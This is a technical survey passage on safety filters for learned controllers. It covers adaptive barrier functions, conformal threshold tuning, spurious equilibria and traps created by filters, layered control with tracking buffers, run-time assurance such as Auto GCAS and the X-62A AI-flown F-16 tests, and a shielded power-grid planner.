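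A disturbance can make low rates unworkable. In the earlier example of the weak inverter, returning sunlight raises e by at least 0.01 per second whatever the filter does. At e = 0.03, the margin falls from 0.02 to 0.01 at best, so the rate has to be at least 0.5. At e = 0.04, the rate has to be 1, and at any higher e no rate works. A network that lowers the rate in response to danger would therefore leave the filter with no valid command in these dangerous states.

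The designer can therefore restrict the network's output to a feasible range:

γ = γ_min + s·(γ_max − γ_min), with s between 0 and 1.

The network outputs s. The lower limit, γ_min, is 1 − h_best/h, or zero if that is negative, where h_best is the largest margin that any permitted command can leave at the next step. The gain-mismatch rule sets the upper limit, γ_max. For example, if the filter uses an assumed gain of 0.2 and the true gain could be as high as 0.4, γ_max is 0.5. If γ_min exceeds γ_max, no rate meets both requirements, so the filter needs a fallback.

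A low rate also lets the filter safely measure its own error. With γ = 0.25 at e = 0.03, the voltage is predicted to rise to 0.035 at most. If it rises to 0.04, the command has used twice as much margin as predicted, so the true gain is twice the assumed one, and the filter can raise its rate to 0.5 but no further. A rate of 1 would have revealed the same error, but only after the voltage had reached 0.07.

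### Moving the switching point after errors

Some filters have no explicit model to correct. Huriot and colleagues work with robots whose only observations are camera images, and their filter uses a network to estimate how safe each command is. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the filter switches to the learned safe policy. Their method, adaptive conformal filtering, adjusts this threshold.

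After every step, the filter uses the new image to recalculate the value it should have predicted. The score for that step is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic, or zero if it wasn't. The filter collects these scores and sets its extra margin q at the level that a fraction 1 − a of them do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of scores. It counts a miss when the next score is above q, and then updates a:

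a(t+1) = a(t) + λ·(a* − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 or 0, a* is the target miss rate and λ is the learning speed. In the car experiment described below, a* was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. A miss therefore lowers a by 0.04, which tends to increase the margin, and every other step raises it by 0.01.

Suppose a similar filter on the feeder has nine scores, six of them zero and the others 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006. With a = 0.2, the margin q is the eighth smallest score, 0.002. The next prediction is too optimistic by 0.004, which is more than q, so it counts as a miss. After the miss, a falls to 0.16, and q becomes the largest of the ten scores, 0.006.

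Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer between two obstacles, with random changes to its speed, its steering or both. They also tested it on a harder Safety Gymnasium task with fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives average numbers of steps per run, out of about 600 for the first task and 1,000 for the second. The target miss rate was 20% in all cases.

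| Task | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive threshold | Steps under the safe policy, fixed | Steps under the safe policy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Car, random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Car, random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
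| Safety Gymnasium | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 | 435.0 | 424.4 |

On the first task, the adaptive filter used the safe policy more often than the fixed filter, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well. The Safety Gymnasium result is stronger because the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many unsafe steps while using the safe policy slightly less, and the robot reached about as many goals (1.20 per run against 1.16). With either filter, however, the robot reached far fewer goals than the 5.92 it reached without one. A target of 10% reduced the unsafe steps to 19.9 and the goals to 0.80.

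A weakness of these counts is that they depend on the same network the filter used. A step counted as "unsafe" when that network's learned value was too low, whether or not the robot hit something.

### Why a low error rate can still mean a crash

Huriot and colleagues prove that the average miss rate approaches a*. They add up the updates to a, which over T steps total λ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses. Since a cannot go far below 0 or above 1, this difference stays bounded as T grows. If a starts at 0.2, the average after T steps is within 17/T of the target. This bound is less than 0.02 after 1,000 steps, but 0.17 after 100.

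The bound does not determine when the misses happen. Suppose the network's predictions are exactly right for the first 80 steps, so that a rises from 0.2 to 1 and the extra margin is zero. If the plant then changes and every prediction is too optimistic, each miss lowers a by 0.04, but the many zero scores in the history keep the margin at zero until after the twentieth miss. The miss rate over the 100 steps is then exactly the target of 20%, even though the filter added no extra margin during any of the misses.

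A miss doesn't always lead to an accident, since the robot may be far from any obstacle when the network is too optimistic. An accident can also happen without a miss if the network's predictions at consecutive steps are consistent but both wrong. And when the filter does switch to the learned safe policy, that policy isn't guaranteed to be safe. This soft guarantee is reasonable for a robot that can survive a few bumps, but a feeder with hard limits needs a fixed worst-case filter underneath, with the adaptive threshold only adding caution.

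### Quiet periods and sudden changes

Small commands give a filter little information about the plant's gain. Suppose the feeder's gain is now 0.4, and errors in the voltage readings can make the change in e look up to 0.001 too large or too small. A command of 0.05 then gives a gain estimate between 0.38 and 0.42, but a command of 0.001 could give one anywhere from −0.6 to 1.4. The stable policy of Feng and colleagues sends no commands while the voltage is inside its band, so a rerouted line may go unnoticed for hours, until the midday sun pushes the voltage out of the band and the inverter has to act.

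Control engineers call a run persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough to reveal every unknown parameter. An operator can deliberately create some of this variation with test commands. At e = 0, a test command of 0.05 moves the voltage by no more than 0.02 if the gain is at most 0.4, so the test is safe and provides a lot of information for tuning the filter. Near a limit, the same test could push the voltage past it.

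Sudden changes are a problem even with good data. The proofs for adaptive barrier functions assume constant parameters, and a jump can use up the whole combined margin at once. Suppose e is 0.045, there is no drift and the estimate is correctly zero, so hₐ is 0.005. If the sun comes out and the drift jumps to 0.01 per second, the penalty for the estimation error becomes 0.02 with Γ = 0.0025. hₐ then drops to −0.015, and the guarantee is lost before the voltage has moved. Set-membership identification also never restores a value it has discarded. If earlier data ruled out a gain of 0.4, the filter will keep excluding it even after the utility reroutes the line.

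Look-back selection takes time to respond to a change because its window still contains old data. With candidate gains of 0.2 and 0.4, a five-step window and commands of equal size, the 0.4 model fits better only three steps after the gain changes from 0.2 to 0.4. The delay is longer if the filter has been reducing the commands as the voltage nears its limit, because the older, larger commands have more weight in the fit. A one-step window would respond immediately, but a single noisy reading could then select the wrong model. At a barrier rate of 1, one bad command can break the limit, so even a filter that learns fast has to start from a cautious rate.

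### When the safe set moves

Tightening a limit can leave the plant outside the safe set in operation as well as in training, and a filter tightens its own limit when it raises its extra margin after a miss. If that limit drops to 0.04 while the bus is at 0.045, a filter with a barrier rate of 0.5 requires the bus to return to 0.0425 within the next second. A strong inverter can do this easily, but the weak inverter can't while sunlight is returning, so its filter has no valid command even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The designer can avoid this by tightening the limit no faster than the inverter can lower the voltage.

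Gradual tightening works only if the real safe set has not changed. The car from the earlier examples has a margin of 40 metres when it is 140 metres from the wall at 40 metres per second. If it drives onto a wet road that halves its braking, the margin becomes −60 metres. For barriers that depend on the model in this way, AL-Sunni and colleagues exclude such cases in their proof by assuming that a change in the plant never by itself puts the present state outside the new set. An adaptive filter could identify the wet road within a few steps, but the car would still hit the wall unless it could steer around it. To prevent this, the filter would have had to allow for weaker braking before the car reached the wet road.

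## Can a safety filter destabilise a stable policy?

Even a filter with an exact model can destabilise a stable policy. The Lyapunov proof shows that V decreases when the plant receives the policy's own commands, so it does not cover commands that the filter has changed.

This does no harm on the one-bus feeder. With steady sunshine and demand, a command of zero is always safe, so the filter can only shorten the policy's step. The deviation still shrinks, because it ends between its present value and the value the stable policy would have given it. With two buses, the filter can block the policy completely. In the earlier case where only bus A has a working inverter, every command that lowers A from 0.10 also pushes B below its limit, so a filter that protects B holds A at 0.10 forever, whereas the policy alone would have brought A back into its band.

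### A robot stopped by a disc

A robot moving in a plane shows the geometry more clearly. Its command is its velocity, and its policy is u = (−x, −y), where (x, y) is its position. Without a filter it heads straight for the origin, and V = ½(x² + y²) falls all the way. An obstacle, a disc of radius 1, has its centre at (2, 0), and the filter uses the barrier

h = (x − 2)² + y² − 1.

At (3, 0), the policy commands a velocity of (−3, 0), straight into the disc. Since h is zero there, the filter allows no inward component, so the nearest permitted velocity is zero. The robot stops and V stays at 4.5.

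The filter has created an equilibrium, a state at which the plant stays at rest, that the policy alone does not have. Changing the barrier rate α cannot remove it. Whenever the filter changes a command, the margin h shrinks at exactly the permitted rate, ḣ = −αh. At rest ḣ is zero, so h must be zero too, whatever α is. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a plain filter can create equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set, and that neither the barrier rate nor the choice of h for that set affects where they are.

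To find out whether nearby paths escape, let θ be the robot's angle around the disc, measured from (3, 0). On the edge, the filter removes the inward part of the velocity and leaves the part along the edge, which gives

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ.

Near θ = 0 the angle doubles about every 0.35 seconds. A robot that starts on the edge with y = 0.01 slides around the disc for 2.9 seconds, leaves the edge at 120°, and continues to the origin. Only robots that start exactly on the x-axis beyond the disc end up at (3, 0). This point is a saddle point, an equilibrium that attracts paths from some directions and repels them in others. A gust or a little sensor noise would free a real robot, though the robot might lose several seconds.

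No safe controller whose commands vary continuously with position can steer a robot around a bounded obstacle to the origin from every starting point. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and between these there must be starting points from which it does neither. A designer can therefore expect a single saddle point at best.

### When the stopping point becomes a trap

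Now suppose the policy corrects sideways errors more strongly, with u = (−x, −ky). The motion along the edge becomes

dθ/dt = sin θ · (2 + (1 − k) cos θ),

which is about (3 − k)θ near (3, 0). If k is above 3, the angle shrinks and the robot slides back to (3, 0) from either side. The policy pulls it towards the x-axis faster than it can slide away around the disc.

With k = 4, the trap catches every robot that meets the edge within 48° of the axis. A robot that starts at (6, 3) corrects most of its sideways error before it reaches the disc. If the barrier rate is so high that the filter hardly acts before then, the robot meets the edge at about 11° and gets stuck. This policy removes sideways errors four times as fast as the original, so an engineer who compared the two without the filter could easily choose the one that fails.

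There are also saddle points at 48° on either side, which separate the robots that get caught from those that escape. This fits a general result from Mestres and colleagues. In a plane with one bounded obstacle, if every unwanted equilibrium is either a saddle point or a trap, there is one more saddle point than traps. If the safe set is bounded and connected, the two numbers are equal, and both can be zero.

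Traps can occur without obstacles. In one of their examples, a robot must stay inside a circular room, and its stable linear policy sometimes moves it away from the origin before bringing it back. At (3, 3), on the wall, the policy's velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out of the room. The filter cancels this velocity, so the robot stops, and robots from the surrounding area also end up stuck at that point.

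Retuning the policy does not always help. Mestres and colleagues study one plant with two state variables, a single command and a curved obstacle, and find a trap that exists for every stabilising linear policy. A nonlinear policy might avoid it.

### Cycles and switching

In three dimensions, a filtered plant can also move in a circle forever. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The nominal motion approaches the origin at a rate of 1 along the x-axis and 6 in the other two directions, while rotating around the x-axis. With the filter, if a robot starts on a certain circle on the far side of the ball, about 0.92 from the x-axis, it stays on that circle and completes a lap every 6.3 seconds, whatever the barrier rate.

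Judging by the rates, few robots would probably stay on this circle in practice. A sideways rate of 6 makes (3, 0, 0) a trap, as in the plane, and the circle is the edge of the region that leads to it. A small push inwards sends the robot to the trap, and a small push outwards lets it escape. In a plane, a high enough barrier rate rules out such cycles.

Switching between filtered and unfiltered motion can also cause instability. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) discusses a flexible two-mass system, studied by Marchese and colleagues, that can be unstable when it switches between motion with and without the filter's correction, even if each is stable on its own. To avoid this, the paper designs a nominal controller that never triggers the filter and proves that this controller is safe and stable.

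A barrier built from the policy's own Lyapunov function, h = c − V, has the same effect, but the set V ≤ c must fit within the limits and can be small. For the robot with u = (−x, −y), the largest circle around the origin that doesn't overlap the disc has radius 1, so the robot could not start beyond the obstacle.

### Putting stability into the filter

Another approach is to give the filter a stability constraint as well as a safety constraint. At each step it solves this QP:

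minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dV/dt ≤ −λV and dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where λ sets how fast V must fall. If this program always has a solution, the plant is both safe and stable.

At (3, 0), no velocity satisfies both constraints. With V = ½(x² + y²), the stability constraint requires an x-velocity of at most −1.5λ, while the safety constraint requires at least zero. Designers usually resolve the conflict by relaxing the stability constraint to dV/dt ≤ −λV + w, where w is a slack variable, and adding a penalty ρw² to the objective. At (3, 0), the relaxed program returns a velocity of zero, so the robot stops just as it did with the plain filter.

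*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that the relaxed program can create a stable equilibrium away from the origin. The paper's version has no nominal command and minimises ‖u‖² + ρw², so stability depends entirely on the relaxed constraint. In its example, V = ½(6x² + y²), and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). Robots get stuck at the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5). One that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, also failed to reach the origin.

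Their condition for a trap compares the curvatures of V and h at an equilibrium on the boundary, where the gradient of V is c times the gradient of h. The equilibrium is a trap if V curves more than c times as strongly as h in every direction along the boundary. At the top of this obstacle, c is 4.5/1.5 = 3, and the curvature along the boundary is 6 for V and 1 for h, so the condition holds. The threshold of k = 3 in the disc example follows from the same comparison.

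Relaxing the constraint can cause trouble even where there is no obstacle. Consider a plant that drifts away from zero by itself, dx/dt = x + u, with V = ½x², λ = 1 and ρ = 2. Solving the relaxed program at every x gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x²)/(1 + 2x²).

This is positive between 0 and 1, so the plant moves away from the origin and settles at 1. Near the origin, the program allows a small amount of slack because this adds less to its objective than the command that would stabilise the plant. A heavier penalty on slack moves the resting point closer to the origin, to 0.1 for ρ = 200, but never to zero. A plain filter around a stable policy could not create this equilibrium, because the equilibrium lies inside the safe set.

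Reis and colleagues propose rotating V as the robot approaches an obstacle. An extra constraint prevents the gradients of V and h from lining up near the boundary, so the robot is never pushed straight at the obstacle. They prove that this excludes equilibria on the boundary if the barrier function is convex, V is not perfectly round and the plant's commands can move it in every direction. They do not prove that every path reaches the origin, although every path shown in their simulations did.

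### One variable stays safe while another runs away

A limit often involves only part of the state. The filter then controls the variables in the limit, and the rest, which engineers call the internal state, may grow without bound. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, illustrate this with a plant that has one command and three variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃.

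The limit is x₁ ≥ 0. The command u affects x₁ only through x₂, so the filter uses a higher-order barrier with rates of 2 and 3, which requires u ≥ −5x₂ − 6x₁. The nominal policy is a linear quadratic regulator. Without the filter, it brings all three variables to a target whether a is −1 or 1.

With a = −1, the filter changes the commands slightly, x₁ stays nonnegative and the plant still reaches its target. With a = 1, x₁ again stays nonnegative, but x₃ grows without bound. The reason is that the filter keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative. Their sum is 3x₁ + x₂, so

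dx₃/dt = x₃ + (3x₁ + x₂) ≥ x₃.

Once x₃ is positive, it at least doubles every 0.7 seconds. From a value of 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds, and no command the filter permits can stop this growth. In the simulation, the policy alone would have stayed within the limit. The filter intervened only because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier allowed, and its correction caused the failure.

From some states, a better filter could not help either. The difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ starts above x₁, the difference grows forever under any controller that keeps x₁ nonnegative. Mestres and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that every linear plant with fewer commands than state variables has some limit that causes this problem. The designer then has to include the internal state in the definition of safety, because the original limit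 does not cover it.

Choi and colleagues test for this problem with a minimum-phase condition, a term from classical control theory. In its simplest form, the condition requires the internal state to settle when the margin to the limit is held steady. In the example, holding x₁ steady makes x₂ zero and leaves dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + a·x₃, which settles only if a is negative. A broader version lets the margin respond to the internal state, as long as the margin stays nonnegative. For linear plants with one command, this freedom makes no difference, and the internal state still has to settle by itself.

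The freedom does help on nonlinear plants. Choi and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole that had to stay within 60° of upright. When the barrier constraint was always at its limit, the pole stayed within range but the cart kept drifting. They then designed a controller that leaned the pole to bring the cart back. With a barrier rate of 2, the cart still drifted because the pole could not respond fast enough, but with a rate of 10, everything stayed bounded. A designer who lowers the barrier rate to protect the feeder against an underestimated gain should therefore check that the internal state can still settle.

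If the condition and a few further assumptions hold, and commands can be as large as necessary, the theorem guarantees that suitable commands exist, but not that every policy is safe behind the filter. It also gives a Lyapunov function that never conflicts with the barrier, so the strict program, which has no slack, always has a solution.

An extra command can make up for a failed condition. Choi and colleagues added one that acts directly on x₃ and required the filter to use it to stabilise x₃, which solved the problem for a = 1. They did the same for a cart-pole with a second motor. The policy aimed for a pole angle of 55° but overshot to more than 60°. The plain filter prevented this by pushing the cart, which then kept moving. Adding a stability constraint on the cart's position and speed stopped the drift, and the pole still reached 55° without exceeding 60°.

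### Tuning the policy and the filter together

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) optimise the policy and the filter together. They adjust the gains of a linear policy, the barrier rate and the weights that define which safe command is "nearest" to the nominal one.

Changing the filter's weights can remove a trap without changing the policy. On the disc with k = 4, if the filter gives a squared sideways correction half the weight of a squared forward one, the angle near (3, 0) changes at the rate (6 − 4)θ instead of (3 − 4)θ, so the robot escapes. The filter is equally safe with either set of weights, because they affect only which safe command it chooses.

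The training method simulates the filtered plant from 512 random starts at a time and penalises distance from the origin during the run and at the end. Each update must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition on the policy, so if the initial policy is stable, every later one is too. Reinforcement learning with a filter in place can also produce policies that get around traps, but it does not normally include such a condition.

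Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated two-dimensional tasks. In a circular room, the initial controller had a trap and another unwanted equilibrium, and training removed both. With one round obstacle, training removed the trap and left what appeared to be a single unstable equilibrium, which is the best possible result. The hardest task had five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangle, and the initial controller had three traps. After training, all the remaining equilibria were unstable and every sampled path reached the origin.

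The Lyapunov condition guarantees stability only for the policy without its filter, so the evidence that the traps are gone comes from simulated paths. The stability constraints also apply only to linear plants and linear policies, whereas most learned policies are neural networks.

### Counting the cost of later corrections

Many of these difficulties arise because the filter makes the smallest correction now, regardless of what it will have to do later. In Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, a neural network W estimates the total squared correction that the filter will need from a given state onwards. For each command, the filter calculates

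r = W(next state) − W(present state) + ‖u − u_nom‖².

If W is exact, r is zero for the best command and positive for any other. The filter minimises the current correction plus a penalty for r above a chosen tolerance. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so an error in W can make the filter wasteful but not unsafe, provided the plant model is correct and a safe command always exists.

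This filter may change a command that is currently safe. In one simulated quadrotor flight, the ordinary filter passed the first command unchanged, which raised the estimated future cost by 2.04. The new filter made a correction with a cost of 0.72 and lowered the estimated future cost by 0.70. Over the whole flight, the new filter made 57% less total correction than the ordinary one, and the closest distance to an obstacle was 22 centimetres instead of 6.

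The table gives averages over 100 test flights past two spherical obstacles.

| Filter | Total squared correction | Time per command |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Barrier filter applied to a command based on long-term task cost | 188.8 | 0.50 ms |
| Filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter needed less correction than the ordinary one in every flight, and two more networks trained from different starting values gave similar reductions. It achieved most of the predictive filter's improvement in about an eighth of the time. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the simulation matched the filter's model exactly. Autenrieb and colleagues give a condition under which the learned filter is guaranteed to beat the ordinary one, but it can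 be checked only after both filters have flown.

The method should discourage a robot from stopping at (3, 0) in the disc example. Staying there requires a squared correction of 9 every second forever, while going around the disc requires only a finite total. Autenrieb and colleagues do not prove that their filter avoids traps or preserves stability. Their flights do not test these properties either, because flights with the ordinary filter also reached the goal every time.

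## How do layers that run at different speeds work together?

Engineers usually design each layer using a simplified model of the others. They assume that a faster layer carries out commands from the slower layer above it instantly, and that those commands hardly change while the faster layer acts on them. Both assumptions are nearly true when the layers run at very different speeds, but a safety proof must include a bound on the error they introduce.

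### The tracking bound

On the one-bus feeder, a real inverter doesn't reach the commanded rate u instantly. A fast control loop inside it adjusts the electronics until the delivered rate w matches u. The assumptions of the two layers fit into one inequality for the tracking error D = |w − u|:

dD/dt ≤ −λD + μ

If the fast loop removes error at rate λ and the layers above change the command no faster than rate μ, any initial error dies away and the remaining error is at most μ/λ. For example, if λ is 2 per second and the command changes by at most 0.02 per second, the remaining error is at most 0.01.

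The filter restricts u, but the voltage responds to w. In continuous time, a filter that requires 0.2u ≤ αh therefore guarantees only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − 0.2D.

With α = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the voltage can exceed its limit by up to 0.2 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.004. The filter can prevent this by subtracting a buffer δ = 0.2μ/λ, so that it requires 0.2u ≤ αh − δ. It then allows no upward command once the margin has fallen to δ/α, and the usable limit becomes

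e ≤ 0.05 − 0.2μ/(αλ).

In this example the usable limit is 0.046. The limit drops to 0.03 if the command is allowed to change five times as fast, and doubling the fast loop's speed would then recover half of the difference.

Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version of this rule. The fast loop must be faster than the barrier rate (λ > α), and the guarantee holds only from certain starting states. For the feeder, these are the states within the limit where

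(λ − α)·h + δ ≥ 0.2D.

If a planner above the filter suddenly changes the command by 0.1, D rises to 0.1 and, with the numbers above, the bus needs a margin of at least 0.012 at that moment. Raising the barrier rate from 0.5 to 1.5 shrinks the permanent buffer from 0.004 to about 0.001, but it makes sudden changes of plan more dangerous. The bus then needs a margin of at least 0.036, which it has only if e is 0.014 or less. The planner can avoid the problem by spreading the change over five seconds, which respects the limit of 0.02 per second.

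The filter also changes the command. As the voltage approaches its limit, an active filter lowers u at the rate αw. With α = 0.5 and a delivered rate of 0.04, u falls at 0.02 per second, and at any higher delivered rate it falls faster than the filter's buffer was designed for. So μ has to bound the combined changes from the policy, the planner and the filter. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that certifying such a bound for a complex robot is itself a hard problem.

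### One update, from data to installation

The tuning layer changes the numbers in these formulas, so an update can invalidate engineers' earlier checks. Suppose the feeder runs the policy u = −8e behind a filter with a barrier rate of 0.5. The policy is stable at the original gain of 0.2. The utility then reroutes the line, which raises the gain to 0.3.

The cycle starts when the controller issues a command of 0.05 and measures a voltage change of 0.015, with an error of at most 0.001, so the gain must be between 0.28 and 0.32. The revised model should keep this whole range instead of one best estimate, because each certificate has a different worst case. For example, a filter that limits upward commands should use 0.32, and one that has to push the voltage down should use 0.28.

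Next come the checks:

- The old filter passes, because a barrier rate of 0.5 with an assumed gain of 0.2 tolerates any true gain up to 0.4.
- The policy fails, because it is too steep for every gain in the new range. The slope has to be below 2/0.32 = 6.25.
- The tracking buffer grows in proportion to the gain, from 0.004 to 0.0064, which lowers the usable limit from 0.046 to about 0.044.
- The bus has to be inside the new limit when the new filter starts. If it is at 0.045, the utility must first lower the voltage or tighten the limit gradually.

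Since one check has failed, the utility shouldn't install the update. It shouldn't keep the old version either, because the data show that the old policy is unstable. It needs a fallback that works for every plausible plant. One candidate is to run u = −4e, which is stable for any gain below 0.5, behind the cautious filter. Engineers can then make the new policy less steep and repeat the checks. When everything passes, they should install the policy, filter and buffer together between two control steps, because nobody has checked the new policy with the old filter.

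All these checks take a few multiplications on the feeder, but Li and colleagues' check for the planar quadrotor took 58 hours. A drone that picks up a heavier load can't wait that long for a new check. Engineers can instead verify a whole range of loads in advance and let the tuning layer choose only within that range. Otherwise, the checking time limits how often the slow layer can update the others.

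### Handing control to a backup

The Simplex architecture makes the fallback a permanent part of the controller. Like a backup filter, its decision module switches from a complex, high-performance controller to a simple, verified one while recovery is still possible. Aircraft engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance.

The decision module doesn't have to repeat its full calculation at every step. Gatekeeper, one of the filters that Kim and colleagues compare, stores the switching time that its search finds and counts it down, so the nominal policy can run without a new search until that time expires. In a simulated highway drive, the filter acted every 0.05 seconds and the average certified time was 6 seconds, so one search could in principle cover 120 intervals. Gatekeeper never interfered with the nominal policy in that test, whereas model predictive shielding left the policy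 in control only 67.5% of the time, although the lane ahead was clear. A stored certificate depends on a forecast, however. If a neighbouring car swerves after one second, the certificate may not hold for the other five, so an unexpected observation has to trigger a new search.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona, has the best service record of any such backup. It takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot, as *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains. According to Air Combat Command, tests that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software.

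The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses to them. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. This record is strong evidence that an automatic switch can work in service, but a count of saves doesn't measure how often the system intervenes needlessly. The nominal controller in these aircraft is also a trained human, who probably needs rescuing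 less often than a new learned policy would.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA, has flown learned policies with a human as the backup. AI agents had earlier beaten human pilots in all five of their simulated dogfights. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), nobody at that stage had trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

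Flight tests began in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, which are the data that an update cycle needs. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and Breaking Defense reports that they sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. The agents completed 21 test missions before the first dogfight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. These accounts describe flight tests that gradually took on more risk, but they don't describe formal certificates that engineers recheck after each change.

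In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base says safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, and DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that they never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft were little more than a second apart. A human can hardly notice and correct a fault in that time, so a safety pilot can't be the only protection.

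Later work has separated the layers more clearly. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in Air Force tests in April 2026, engineers tried stricter rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within user-set operating limits. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), AI agents flew 27 intercepts in eight X-62A flights after three months of integration and ground testing. DARPA (2026) has also put AI agents in control of a standard F-16 without changing its core software, and the pilot can take over with a switch.

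The flights show that learned policies can operate behind such protections on a real fighter. The published accounts give no figures on automatic interventions, so we can't tell from them how much each protection contributed.

### Correcting a filter built on a simple robot model

The feeder's tracking bound takes one line of algebra because the feeder's equations are simple. Finding a barrier function for a legged robot's full equations is usually impractical. Engineers therefore treat the robot as a point that can move at any commanded velocity, build the filter for this point, and use a tracking controller to make the robot follow it. The robot can't stop instantly as the point can, so a velocity that is safe for the point may carry the robot into an obstacle.

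Compton and colleagues correct the filter with a buffer δ(x) that depends on the robot's full state. They call the result a predictive control barrier function, a name Wabersich and Zeilinger also use for a different method, which returns a system to the safe set. To find the buffer for one state, a program starts with δ = 0, simulates the full robot with the filter running, and records the worst shortfall in the barrier condition. It then raises δ in proportion to that shortfall and repeats the simulation until the shortfall is gone. The resulting buffer is large only where the robot is about to track badly, whereas a constant buffer has to cover the worst case everywhere.

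The repeated simulations are slow, so the group trained a neural network to estimate δ directly. Underestimating δ can cause a collision, while overestimating it only wastes space, so the group penalised underestimates more heavily in training. They also varied the position of the robot's centre of mass in the training simulations, because the real robot is highly sensitive to it.

ARCHER, the robot used to test the method, hops on a spring-loaded foot and turns in the air with three flywheels. Its full model has 16 state variables, while the filter's model has only two. The robot can't change its velocity until it lands, so a bad velocity at take-off lasts for the whole hop. On a course with several obstacles, the robot broke its safety limit several times with the plain filter. It stayed within the limit when the program calculated δ during the run, and also when the network estimated δ.

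The version that used simulations could update δ only about five times a second, too slowly to follow changes within a hop. Compton and colleagues think it relied partly on the barrier condition's natural tolerance of errors. The network updated δ 100 times a second. Its buffer rose while the robot was in the air and dropped sharply at each landing, when the robot could correct its velocity again.

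In a separate simulation, the tracking controller was slower than the barrier rate, which violates the condition λ > α. The plain filter failed there too, but both corrected filters stayed safe. This is encouraging because engineers often can't confirm that condition on a real robot. But the proof covers only the exact δ, which accounts for the entire future. The program simulates a limited horizon and the network approximates the program, so neither version that ran on the robot has the guarantee. The hardware evidence is also limited to one trial shown for each filter.

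### A planner above a simulation shield

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a learned planner on simulated transmission grids, with and without a filter called a shield. The planner chooses whether to disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would exceed its rated load. The table compares versions of the system with parts removed. A loading of 1 means a line is at its rated load, and a veto is an action the shield blocked. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

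| Test | Version | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced line outage | Plain learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Plain policy and shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Planner and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain learned policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without the planner | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
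| Large grid | Planner without the shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Planner and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the combination did far better than the plain policy with a shield. The shield blocked only one action in every four runs, so nearly all the improvement must have come from the planner. Malik didn't report results for the planner alone in this test, and it might have done just as well.

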